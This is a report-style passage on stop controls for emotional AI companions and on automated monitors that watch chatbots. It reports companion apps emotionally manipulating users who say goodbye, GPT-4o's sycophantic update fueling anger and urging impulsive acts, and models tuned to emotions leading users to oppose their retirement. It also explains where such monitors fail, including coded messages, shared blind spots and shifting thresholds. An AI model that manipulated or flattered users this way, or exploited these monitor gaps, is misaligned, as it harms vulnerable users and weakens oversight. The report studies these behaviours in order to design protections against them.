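The label on a control should name what the control halts. "Microphone off" is a better label than "pause" because its meaning is specific enough for anyone to check whether it is true.

### What machine safety offers

Factories have had standards for stopping machines for decades. The main ones here are IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, and ISO 13850, on emergency stops. Leuze, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, summarises three stop categories:

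- Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the moving parts come to rest however they can.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has braked to a standstill, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, a voice companion would break off mid-word and the connection would close. In a category 1 stop, it would speak a short closing sentence, perhaps with a phone number, and then shut down. In a category 2 stop, it would no longer talk as a companion, but the line would stay open so that the user could still reach somebody.

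ISO 13850 also requires that a single human action be enough to trigger an emergency stop (ISO, 2006). The button then stays engaged until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. Restarting takes a separate, intentional command, according to the trade magazine Control Design. Otherwise a worker who released the button could start a blade while a colleague's hand was still in the machine. The equivalent danger for emotional AI is a silent restart. For example, a phone update that restores an app's microphone access must not also switch emotion inference back on.

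The most useful rule for a chatbot comes from an older edition of the standard, ISO (1996), which requires an emergency stop to override every other function without impairing any facilities for releasing trapped people. A companion chatbot's stop control should likewise not block access to human help, so the app should not hide its crisis number when the conversation ends.

The analogy is weaker for what happens after the halt. A stopped saw cannot cut anyone, so shutting off its power makes sense in an emergency. *Stop Categories*, an engineering guide, notes that ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 rule out category 2 stops, which leave the power on, for emergencies, though a Canadian standard allows them. The guide recommends category 2 for ordinary stops of machinery that needs power to stay safe, such as a device that would drop its load without it. A chatbot talking to someone in despair is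 more like that machinery than like a saw.

Nobody can see whether software has stopped inferring emotions the way workers can see that a saw has stopped. The stop control therefore needs an indicator tied directly to the component, such as a light wired to the microphone's power supply. Stopping a model that detects anger also leaves its earlier labels in customer records, where they can still affect how staff treat people. A complete stop has to block the use of those labels as well.

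### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps earn more when people stay longer, and a user who says goodbye tells the app that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before sending a prewritten goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation to keep the user there.

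Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to farewells were manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so the problem is avoidable. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. Software wrote the user's side of every conversation, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as "real".

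De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting.

| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user well | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
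| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The participants were paid and new to the chatbot, and a minute and a half is a short delay, so the experiment doesn't show that these tactics do lasting harm. It does suggest that people stayed partly out of curiosity and anger, but not because they enjoyed it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after the manipulative reply. Many of these people were being polite to the software, and in three quarters of the conversations the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

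The companion's manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer even though a prominent "End Conversation" button appeared after the reply. A visible exit is not enough if the companion can manipulate people before they use it. A fixed program should therefore handle the exit, so that the language model cannot write the goodbye.

Companies can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem, either. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges. The hint about one more thing had been the most effective tactic, yet people who read it were no more inclined to quit the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. Pleading and grabbing did make people more inclined to quit.

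### Requirements for a user's stop

China's rules already oblige companion services to let users leave promptly, but a developer needs more detail than that. A specification should cover at least these points:

- Reach: the stop works from every screen and while the phone is locked. It works by touch as well as by voice, because a crying user may be hard for speech recognition to understand.
- Steps: one action is enough. Closing the window must count, since only between 12% and 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained a goodbye.
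- Delay: speech ends almost at once, ideally within half a second. Nobody should have to sit through the rest of an answer.
- Completeness: the same action halts the conversation, the microphone and the inference. Deleting stored data should be a separate choice, because someone who leaves in anger may later want the history back. The Chinese measures, in the translation by Geopolitechs, give users options to copy and delete their chat records.
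- Confirmation: the app confirms the stop afterwards, with a tone or a light that goes out. It doesn't first ask whether the user is sure.
- Penalty: leaving costs the user nothing. The companion keeps its memories of the user, and it doesn't sulk at the next conversation.
- Restart: only the user can start again. A notification saying that the companion misses them is an attempt by the company to undo the stop.

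The last two points may cost a company money, so the person responsible for user retention should not have the final say over them.

### People who have no button

Callers, patients and concert-goers have no screen with a stop button. Where staff deal with people individually, the simplest solution is to let people tell any member of staff that they object, and to require that person to halt the analysis. A bank can also let callers opt out by pressing a key at the start of the call. Callers who opt out must not wait longer than the others, so that they can choose freely.

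Some people, such as sedated patients, cannot object to being monitored. For them, monitoring could stop by default, for instance at the end of each shift, unless a nurse decides that the patient still needs it. If the nurse forgot to review the case, the monitoring would then end rather than continue.

Individual stop controls are harder to provide in crowds, because a camera system would have to recognise a person to leave them out of the analysis. That means collecting more biometric data about someone who has opted out. An organiser can instead switch off a whole camera or keep some entrances and seats free of cameras. If neither is practical, nobody in the crowd has an individual stop, which is a good reason not to infer their emotions at all.

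### Users who won't press it

Users who depend on an AI companion may see the stop button, understand it and still not use it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analyses about 800 posts from five Reddit communities on how relationships with companions end. One user kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots to revive a lost companion, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". Another managed to leave by setting rules beforehand, including no "one last message" and no replacement character.

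An app can support such rules by letting users set limits while they are calm. They might choose a time for the companion to stop each night, or name a friend it should suggest calling. Stricter limits should take effect at once, but looser ones only the next day, so that users can't remove a limit at the moment it is meant to help.

A user's stop control and a nightly limit will not be enough in an acute crisis. A person thinking about suicide may not want to stop, and cutting them off at eleven at night could make matters worse. An automated monitor may have to start the intervention, and the system should then replace the nightly limit with a restricted mode that still lets the user reach a person.

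### OpenAI's five-day stop

A user's stop control ends only one conversation, so if a fault affects everyone's conversations, someone at the provider has to stop the model. OpenAI had to do this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was not only flattering people but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

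The company released the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday. Staff watched the early results over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days.

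OpenAI could have stopped the update before launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Yet users' approval was probably part of the cause of the sycophancy, since the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good.

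### Triggers, authority and rollback

The OpenAI case suggests that satisfaction ratings are a poor trigger for an operator's stop, because people may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. A better trigger is an event that reviewers can confirm, such as the companion discouraging users from seeking help in three conversations within a day. The provider should write down the trigger before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away the evidence.

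One person on duty should be able to suspend a version without asking the sales department, but restarting it should require two people who have seen evidence that the fault is gone. This applies the machine-safety rules to an organisation, with a single action to stop and a separate, deliberate decision to restart.

To make a rollback possible, the provider must also keep the last approved version ready to run, together with its settings, and make sure that it can handle data created since. A rollback brings back the old version's faults and does not undo the advice that users have already received. OpenAI found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, so a provider should check what a faulty version has saved about people before the next version uses it.

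Releasing an update gradually limits how many people a slow stop affects. If a million people use a companion every day, five days of a faulty version is five million user-days of exposure, or 250,000 if only 5% of them have it. But this helps only if someone checks for the right problem during the trial. OpenAI tried its update on a small group first, but learned mainly that those users liked it.

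### Character.AI's partial suspension

A provider can also suspend one function for one group of users. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for under-18s by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that the decision followed a growing number of lawsuits. The company phased the chats out gradually. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, it first limited minors to two hours a day, planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, and promised new features for making videos and stories.

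The suspension's effectiveness depends on how accurately the company identifies minors. Character.AI said it would combine its own age model with outside tools. Errors leave some minors with access to their companions and cut some adults off from theirs. Both groups need a quick way to correct the mistake, although minors who still have access are unlikely to ask for one.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban a much-needed intervention but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Tapering resembles a category 1 stop and may have made the ban less distressing, though nobody seems to have compared it with an immediate cut. It also gave minors almost another month of chats that the company had decided they shouldn't have. A provider has to judge in each case whether continuing or stopping is the more urgent danger.

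### When stopping hurts

For software that only labels people, reaching a safe state depends mostly on staffing. A hospital ward that turns off its distress detector can return to regular rounds if it still has enough nurses. If the hospital cut rounds when it bought the tool, turning it off leaves patients less closely watched than they were before the purchase.

Losing a companion chatbot, or part of how it behaves, can itself hurt users. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning them. Companions that had been affectionate began answering sexual advances with "let's change the subject".

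*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from after it. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The counts are small (4 and 63 posts), and mentioning a problem doesn't show that the poster had one. People in distress may also have been more likely to post after the update. But chance would not easily explain the increase, and the forum's moderators were worried enough to post links to suicide prevention hotlines.

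Users reacted similarly when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, although the company had built it as a general assistant. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 and restored it within days after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it, for instance for work. Some users wrote of grief, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye.

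The way OpenAI made the change may also have mattered. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. This difference is suggestive at best, because only 31 posts used such strong words and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. Protest posts also cannot show how most users felt.

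OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. For every hundred million users, that is 100,000 people, and those who had kept choosing an old model for months were probably among the most attached. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of them tried to build their own versions.

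Providers should design a companion's ending carefully because users may grieve, but that grief is a weak reason to keep it running indefinitely. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. If people can't bear to lose a product, continuing it may deepen their dependence and make the eventual ending worse.

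### Offering a way back

It is less clear whether a provider should let people return to the old version. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. For about half of them it had made their companion cold, and for the rest it had changed nothing. On a scale up to 100, expected mourning over a cold companion averaged 51, or 39 if the company offered to restore the original. So the offer helped, but among people whose companion had not changed, mourning was only 8. (It was 16 if they too heard about an option to go back, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change.)

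Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that hope of getting a companion back can also prolong users' pain. Users who believed a change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion, while those who saw the loss as final tended to reflect on it and move on. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily, but they may have been readier to leave anyway, so this doesn't establish that ending it themselves caused the closure.

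These findings are compatible if uncertainty is what hurts users. A provider that can restore the old version should tell users so, tell them how long the option will last, and make sure it works the first time. If the version is gone for good, the provider should say so plainly and should not let a new model imitate it badly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) observes that companions lack the natural endpoints of human relationships, so someone has to design them. Since a court or regulator may order a closure at short notice, a provider should have the final message, chat export and support contacts ready from the first day.

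### Should a chatbot end a conversation during a crisis?

A chatbot should sometimes stop talking to a suicidal user because its replies may be part of the danger. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, which failed to recognise the warning signs. A later lawsuit alleges that the company's design encouraged dependence. A model like OpenAI's sycophantic update, which reinforced negative emotions, could do more damage with each reply. A long conversation may also keep the user from ringing a friend or a doctor.

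A desperate person may feel rejected if a chatbot ends the conversation. Some Replika users described feeling this way when their companions merely changed the subject. A user who is cut off can open another chatbot within seconds, possibly one with fewer safeguards. And if the conversation was the provider's only contact with that person, ending it removes the only way a human could have joined.

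The available studies measured distress over lost companions. They did not compare what happened to suicidal people after a chatbot ended or continued the conversation, so they can't show which is better. The best choice for now is probably something like a category 2 stop, in which the chatbot drops its character and stops trying to prolong the conversation, but keeps it open until a person takes over or the user leaves.

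Wu reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some users hated such changes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote people who believed that their companion was still there, "trapped behind the Safety Layer", and who looked for ways around it. A chatbot should therefore announce the switch, give the reason and explain what the user can still do. If the model's replies have become dangerous, the provider should replace them entirely with a fixed message and a connection to a person.

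### A specification for a voice companion

Suppose a company sells a voice companion for adults, as an app with a small bedside speaker. The times in the table are proposals for a trial, and the company would have to run drills to find out whether it can meet them.

| Event | What happens | Time limit | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user presses the button or says "stop" | Speech, microphone and inference all stop, and the light goes out | Half a second for speech, one second for the rest | The button cuts the microphone's power directly |
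| The user says goodbye | A fixed sentence without a question, then the same stop | Three seconds | Stop without the sentence |
| The user asks for a person | The companion drops its character and states the expected wait | A counsellor answers within 60 seconds | Connect the user to a crisis line by phone |
| A monitor detects possible suicidal intent | The companion announces restricted mode and offers a counsellor | Before its next reply | A recorded message gives emergency numbers, and the line stays open |
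| A user who may be in danger presses stop | The stop works as usual, and the crisis number stays on the screen | One second | A counsellor reviews the case within two minutes |
| Reviewers confirm a harmful pattern | The duty manager suspends the feature or the version | 15 minutes | A deputy can do it alone |
| The suspended version needs replacing | The last approved version returns, with a notice to users | Four hours | Restricted mode for everyone |
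| Somebody wants to restart | Users press the button, and the company needs two people to agree | None | The system stays off |

The speaker can't respond to a spoken "start" after a complete stop, because its microphone is off. Users who want to wake it by voice can choose a standby mode instead, but the light must stay on in that mode because the microphone is on.

The word "stop" will also cause false alarms, since a user describing an argument might say "I told him to stop." The speaker should react only when the word stands alone. It will then occasionally miss a real command, so the button has to work every time. During restricted mode, a spoken "stop" should silence the companion but leave the line to the counsellor open, and the button should still end everything.

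Users should be able to press stop even when they are in danger. A companion app that kept them in the conversation would be using the tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found in such apps, even if the aim was to protect them. The counsellor can still decide to ring the user or, if the danger seems immediate, the emergency services. For this to work, the app has to ask for a phone number at sign-up and explain what it is for.

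The promise of a counsellor within 60 seconds depends on staffing. If the service handles 100,000 conversations a day and one in a thousand leads to a handover, counsellors will receive 100 handovers a day. At half an hour each, that is 50 hours of work, which keeps an average of about two counsellors busy at any time. But if a fifth of the handovers come in the hour after midnight, they will keep ten counsellors busy for that hour, and the company will need a few more to avoid a queue. A company that can't afford them should tell users the real wait and offer the crisis line immediately.

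## Building automated monitors that watch another AI

The voice companion can offer a counsellor only if the company learns in time that a user may be suicidal. People cannot read all 100,000 conversations a day, and most users would not want them to. Companies therefore use a watchdog system, an automated monitor that examines another AI's inputs, outputs or behaviour and raises an alert or acts by itself. It can log an event, show the user a warning, reroute the conversation to another model, block a reply or call a human.

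| Design | What it examines | What it tends to miss | When it can act | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | The user's latest message | Hints, private codes, and harmful replies to calm users | Before the chatbot replies | Warn, reroute or call a human |
| Reply classifier | The chatbot's latest reply | Distress that the chatbot politely ignores | Before the user gets the reply, or later in bulk | Block or log |
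| Conversation reader | Everything said so far | Earlier conversations | After each message or every few turns | Reroute, block, or give the chatbot new instructions |
| Aggregate monitor | Rates across users, groups and weeks | Any one person in danger | After days or weeks | Log, and alert staff |

### A classifier on each message

A message classifier scores each new message for a risk such as suicidal intent and triggers a response if the score passes a cut-off. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes running several classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm, and adjusting the chatbot's response when one detects a problem. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently.

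The best evidence on what such classifiers miss comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes Ash's two-stage classifier. A small model converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot's replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns.

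The researchers, most of whom work for Slingshot, sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Another language model read each conversation four times and flagged 800 in total. Ash's classifier had caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. So even if the classifier was right about all 456, it caught at most 85% of the cases in the flagged conversations.

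The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. In one, a user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not react because the messages never mentioned self-harm. The chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources. In the remaining three conversations, all about self-injury, neither system gave the user crisis resources.

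### A classifier on each reply

A monitor that activates only when a user shows distress will miss harm to calm users. Researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI tested this risk in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026). Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per trial, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose models, and their harmful behaviour did not depend on how far the simulated user's crisis had progressed.

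*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, built at Microsoft, that checks only the chatbot's side of the conversation for eight behaviours. Four are claims to human traits, such as having a body or emotions. The others are telling users that the chatbot needs them, presenting it as a substitute for people, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to invade someone's privacy. A single instance does not prove harm, because the same affectionate sentence can be harmless to one user and bad for another. The paper therefore proposes counting the behaviours over time.

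The monitor works as a cascade. Eight simple statistical models, one for each behaviour, first score an embedding of each reply, with cut-offs low enough to keep at least 90% of true cases in the tuning data. A language model then checks only the replies that score above a cut-off, three times each, and the majority answer is used. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the cascade's detections on human-labelled replies were correct, and it found 76% of the true cases. When the language model checked every reply, 80% of detections were correct and it found 78% of the true cases. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, the cascade needed 97.1% fewer language model checks, which makes it affordable to run on every reply.

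Missing a quarter of cases is tolerable in a system used to find patterns, but not in one meant to block each harmful reply. The monitor was also weakest at detecting claims to have emotions, which is a problem for a companion app. Its precision will probably be lower in ordinary use, because the test replies came from prompts designed to provoke the eight behaviours.

### A model that reads the whole conversation

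*AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) proposes the simplest conversation reader, an "AI chaperone". After each message, the system gives the conversation so far to Claude Opus 4.1 and asks five times whether it shows a parasocial relationship, meaning a one-sided attachment. Enough "yes" votes would end the conversation or make the chatbot rephrase its reply. The test used 30 invented conversations of 20 messages each. Ten were parasocial, ten were only sycophantic and ten were neither.

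| "Yes" votes needed to block | Parasocial blocked | Sycophantic blocked | Neither, but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three of five | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One of five | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The perfect score in the top row is weaker evidence than it appears. Zero false alarms in 20 harmless conversations is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The invented conversations were also obvious. The system blocked the parasocial ones after about two messages on average, while real attachments can take months to form.

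The chaperone also requires a lot of computation. A 20-message conversation needs 100 evaluations, and since each one rereads everything so far, the model processes the equivalent of 1,050 messages. When the rule requires unanimity, Rath and colleagues suggest stopping at the first "no", which would avoid most of the computation in harmless conversations.

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoGuard, a monitor that reads the conversation only every three turns. Separate modules examine the user's emotions, the user's reasoning and the direction of the conversation. A fourth combines their findings into advice for the chatbot, which then softens its replies while staying in character.

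The researchers tested EmoGuard with two Character.AI characters and patients simulated by GPT-4o. Each patient filled in a depression questionnaire before and after the conversation. With EmoGuard, the share with clearly worse scores fell to zero, from 9.4% with one character and 4.2% with the other. But the same characters had produced rates of 29.2% and 8.3% in an earlier round, so some of the improvement could be variation between runs. A language model's questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of how the conversations would affect a depressed person.

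Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, ran a more convincing test for the company Sword Health. Their classifier reads each new message together with all the earlier ones. If it flags a risk, a reasoning model checks whether the user was exaggerating, speaking in metaphors or describing the past. If the reasoning model still finds a risk, the system uses clinical guidelines to instruct the chatbot on its next reply. Five psychologists labelled 662 simulated conversations as the reference for the test.

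The system detected 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. Of individual messages, it detected only 57% of the risky ones, partly because it was often late. In 14% of risky conversations the first alert came one turn after the psychologists had seen a risk, and in 21% it came at least two turns after. When more than one psychologist saw a risk, they agreed on the exact turn in only 61% of cases, so a one-turn delay may be a matter of opinion. Longer delays are more worrying, given how badly late takeovers went at Alibaba.

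The instructions raised the chatbots' estimated share of proper responses to a risk from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The psychologists rated these responses only in risky conversations, so the study does not show how the system treats users it flags by mistake.

### A monitor of the whole service

Some problems appear only in statistics across many conversations, such as an update that makes a chatbot slightly more flattering to everybody. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab built a tool that could detect such a change. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes its 25 classifiers, each a language model given its own question. Five broad classifiers check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence. The narrower ones,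 such as one that checks whether the chatbot used a pet name, run only if a relevant broad classifier finds such signs.

The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than three million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals. An aggregate monitor should therefore track the heaviest users separately, because the average across all users could stay flat while the heaviest users get worse.

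Long conversations can distort such statistics. One version of the tool flagged a whole conversation if it flagged any single message. If each message has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 10 messages has a 1% chance of at least one, but a conversation of 500 messages has a 39% chance. This way of counting could explain part of an apparent link between heavy use and dependence. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis to adjust for this.

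The tool analysed only English conversations, so its results don't cover users who write in other languages. Comparing error rates between groups also takes a lot of work. If 0.15% of conversations contain a real crisis, reviewers would have to read about 67,000 random conversations in each language to find 100 crises and estimate how many the watchdog misses. A company can reduce the reading by picking conversations that a different detector flagged, but it will then overlook crises that both detectors miss.

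### The arithmetic of rare events

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. Two May 2026 OpenAI posts on related safeguards contain no newer estimates.

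Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are in danger. A monitor with 90% sensitivity catches 1,350 and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, which makes 9,985 false alarms. Only 12% of its alerts are true. The general formula for this share, the positive predictive value, is:

share of true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

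| Prevalence | Specificity | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 1% | 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The rows with a prevalence of 1% approximate conditions on a mental-health app such as Ash. Psychologists read 600 random Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The language model in that audit flagged all six and five others, so 55% of its alerts were correct. If it performed equally well on a general chatbot with a prevalence of 0.15%, only 15% of its alerts would be correct.

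The Sword Health system would do much worse. With a specificity of 85%, it would raise almost 150,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be true. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the safe conversations in that test were about mental health and so easy to confuse with risky ones. On a public set of single prompts, the system's specificity was 98%. But a developer who tests a monitor on data where three quarters of the conversations are risky should expect a smaller share of true alerts in practice.

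The estimate of prevalence is fragile for the same reason. The monitor with 99% specificity flags 1.13% of users, about eight times the true rate. A company can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate:

(1.1335% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

If the specificity is 98.9%, the same number of alerts implies a prevalence of only about 0.04%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by a factor of about four. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures, so 0.15% is best read as a rough estimate.

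False alarms matter less for an aggregate monitor. If the number of users in danger doubled to 3,000, weekly alerts would rise 12%, from 11,335 to 12,670. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 2%, so staff would notice the change even though most individual alerts are false. They would still have to check a sample of the alerts, since a popular song about suicide could cause the same rise.

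### Choosing the threshold

Combining two detectors is the usual way to reduce false alarms. Suppose a fast classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a slower model that checks its alerts has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If their errors are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and the slower model has to check only about 5% of users. Sensitivity falls because both detectors must flag a case, and each misses some people in danger.

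Any single detector also has a threshold, and adjusting it to miss fewer cases causes more false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity. The company adjusted its thresholds in response.

The audit of Ash, by contrast, raised its threshold for human review because there were more false alarms than the reviewers could handle. In September 2025, psychologists reviewed every conversation that Ash's classifier had missed but the auditing model had flagged in at least one of its four readings. Of these 276 conversations, 16% contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. For the December sample, the researchers required three flags out of four, and 51% of the 68 conversations reviewed were real cases. The change was reasonable in an audit, and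 the September data offered some reassurance, since none of the conversations with only one or two flags was a real case that lacked crisis resources. In a live service, the same change could leave people in danger without help.

A better method starts from the consequences. If p is the probability that an alert is true, acting makes sense when:

p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

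Suppose missing a suicidal user is 99 times as bad as showing a crisis number to someone who does not need it. The chatbot should then show the number whenever the probability that the user is suicidal exceeds 1%. Sending the police to someone's home by mistake is far more harmful. If missing a suicidal user is only four times as bad as that mistake, the probability must exceed 20% to justify sending them. An alert with a 12% chance of being correct therefore justifies showing the number but not sending the police. These ratios are invented, but they show why one monitor needs several thresholds.

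The monitor's scores have to be calibrated, meaning about 12% of the alerts with a score of 12% are true. Developers can adjust the scores using labelled examples, but they must repeat this when the users or the chatbot change.

### Watchdogs infer emotions too

A monitor that detects distress is also emotional AI and can make the same mistakes as the system it monitors. If it analyses voices, the EU AI Act will usually require human oversight of the monitor too. Analysing only text avoids that requirement but doesn't make the monitor any better at detecting what somebody feels.

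Experts cannot provide a definitive set of correct answers either. In OpenAI's evaluations, clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of rules for mental-health chatbots, two people rated 94 conversations and agreed on the question about crisis resources in 80 of them. Replacing one rater's labels with the other's changed the estimate of how often an automated judge missed problems with crisis resources by almost ten percentage points. A developer who reports a monitor's sensitivity to a decimal place therefore claims more precision than the labels support.

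One remedy is to monitor the chatbot instead of the user, as the Microsoft system does. This kind of monitor can detect that a chatbot is discouraging a user from seeing friends without having to infer whether the user is lonely. But it doesn't detect a suicidal user who receives friendly, unremarkable replies, so a companion app needs to monitor both the chatbot and the user. When signs of distress are unclear, the chatbot can ask the user, though some people will deny being distressed.

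The loss of privacy is the larger drawback. To find 1,500 people in danger, the monitor has to process the conversations of a million, nearly all of whom have given no cause for concern. Phang and colleagues limited the intrusion by storing only category labels, not the conversations. That works well for statistics, but somebody eventually has to read real conversations to check whether the labels are right. Asking for consent, as Slingshot did, is the fairest way to get those conversations. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a user who hides their distress from everyone seems particularly likely to refuse.

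### Similar models, similar blind spots

If a chatbot mishandles 10% of crises and its monitor misses 10%, both fail in 1% of crises if their errors are independent. If they fail on the same crises, the rate stays at 10% and the monitor catches none of the chatbot's failures. Two copies of one model, or two models with similar training, may well miss the same slang or fail to flag the same flattery.

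The chaperone study cannot rule this out, because Claude both wrote and judged the conversations. Anything Claude does not regard as parasocial was unlikely to appear in the test. Ash's results are more encouraging. The chatbot and the classifier worked differently, and the chatbot failed in only three of the 80 cases the classifier missed.

Different models can disagree a great deal, which complicates the obvious remedy of using a monitor from another developer. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 score the same 800 conversations for how far a chatbot encouraged a user's attachment. The two sets of scores ranked the conversations similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, but led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those 10, the measured effects went in opposite directions.

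The main reason was that the judges used the scale differently. Claude gave 52% of replies the lowest score, zero, while GPT-5.2 gave it to 9%. A monitor that raised an alert at any score above zero would have flagged about half of the replies with Claude as the judge and about nine tenths with GPT-5.2. A company that replaces the model behind its monitor has to set every threshold again, even if the new model is better. Neither judge's scores establish which verdict was right, so the company also needs human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect.

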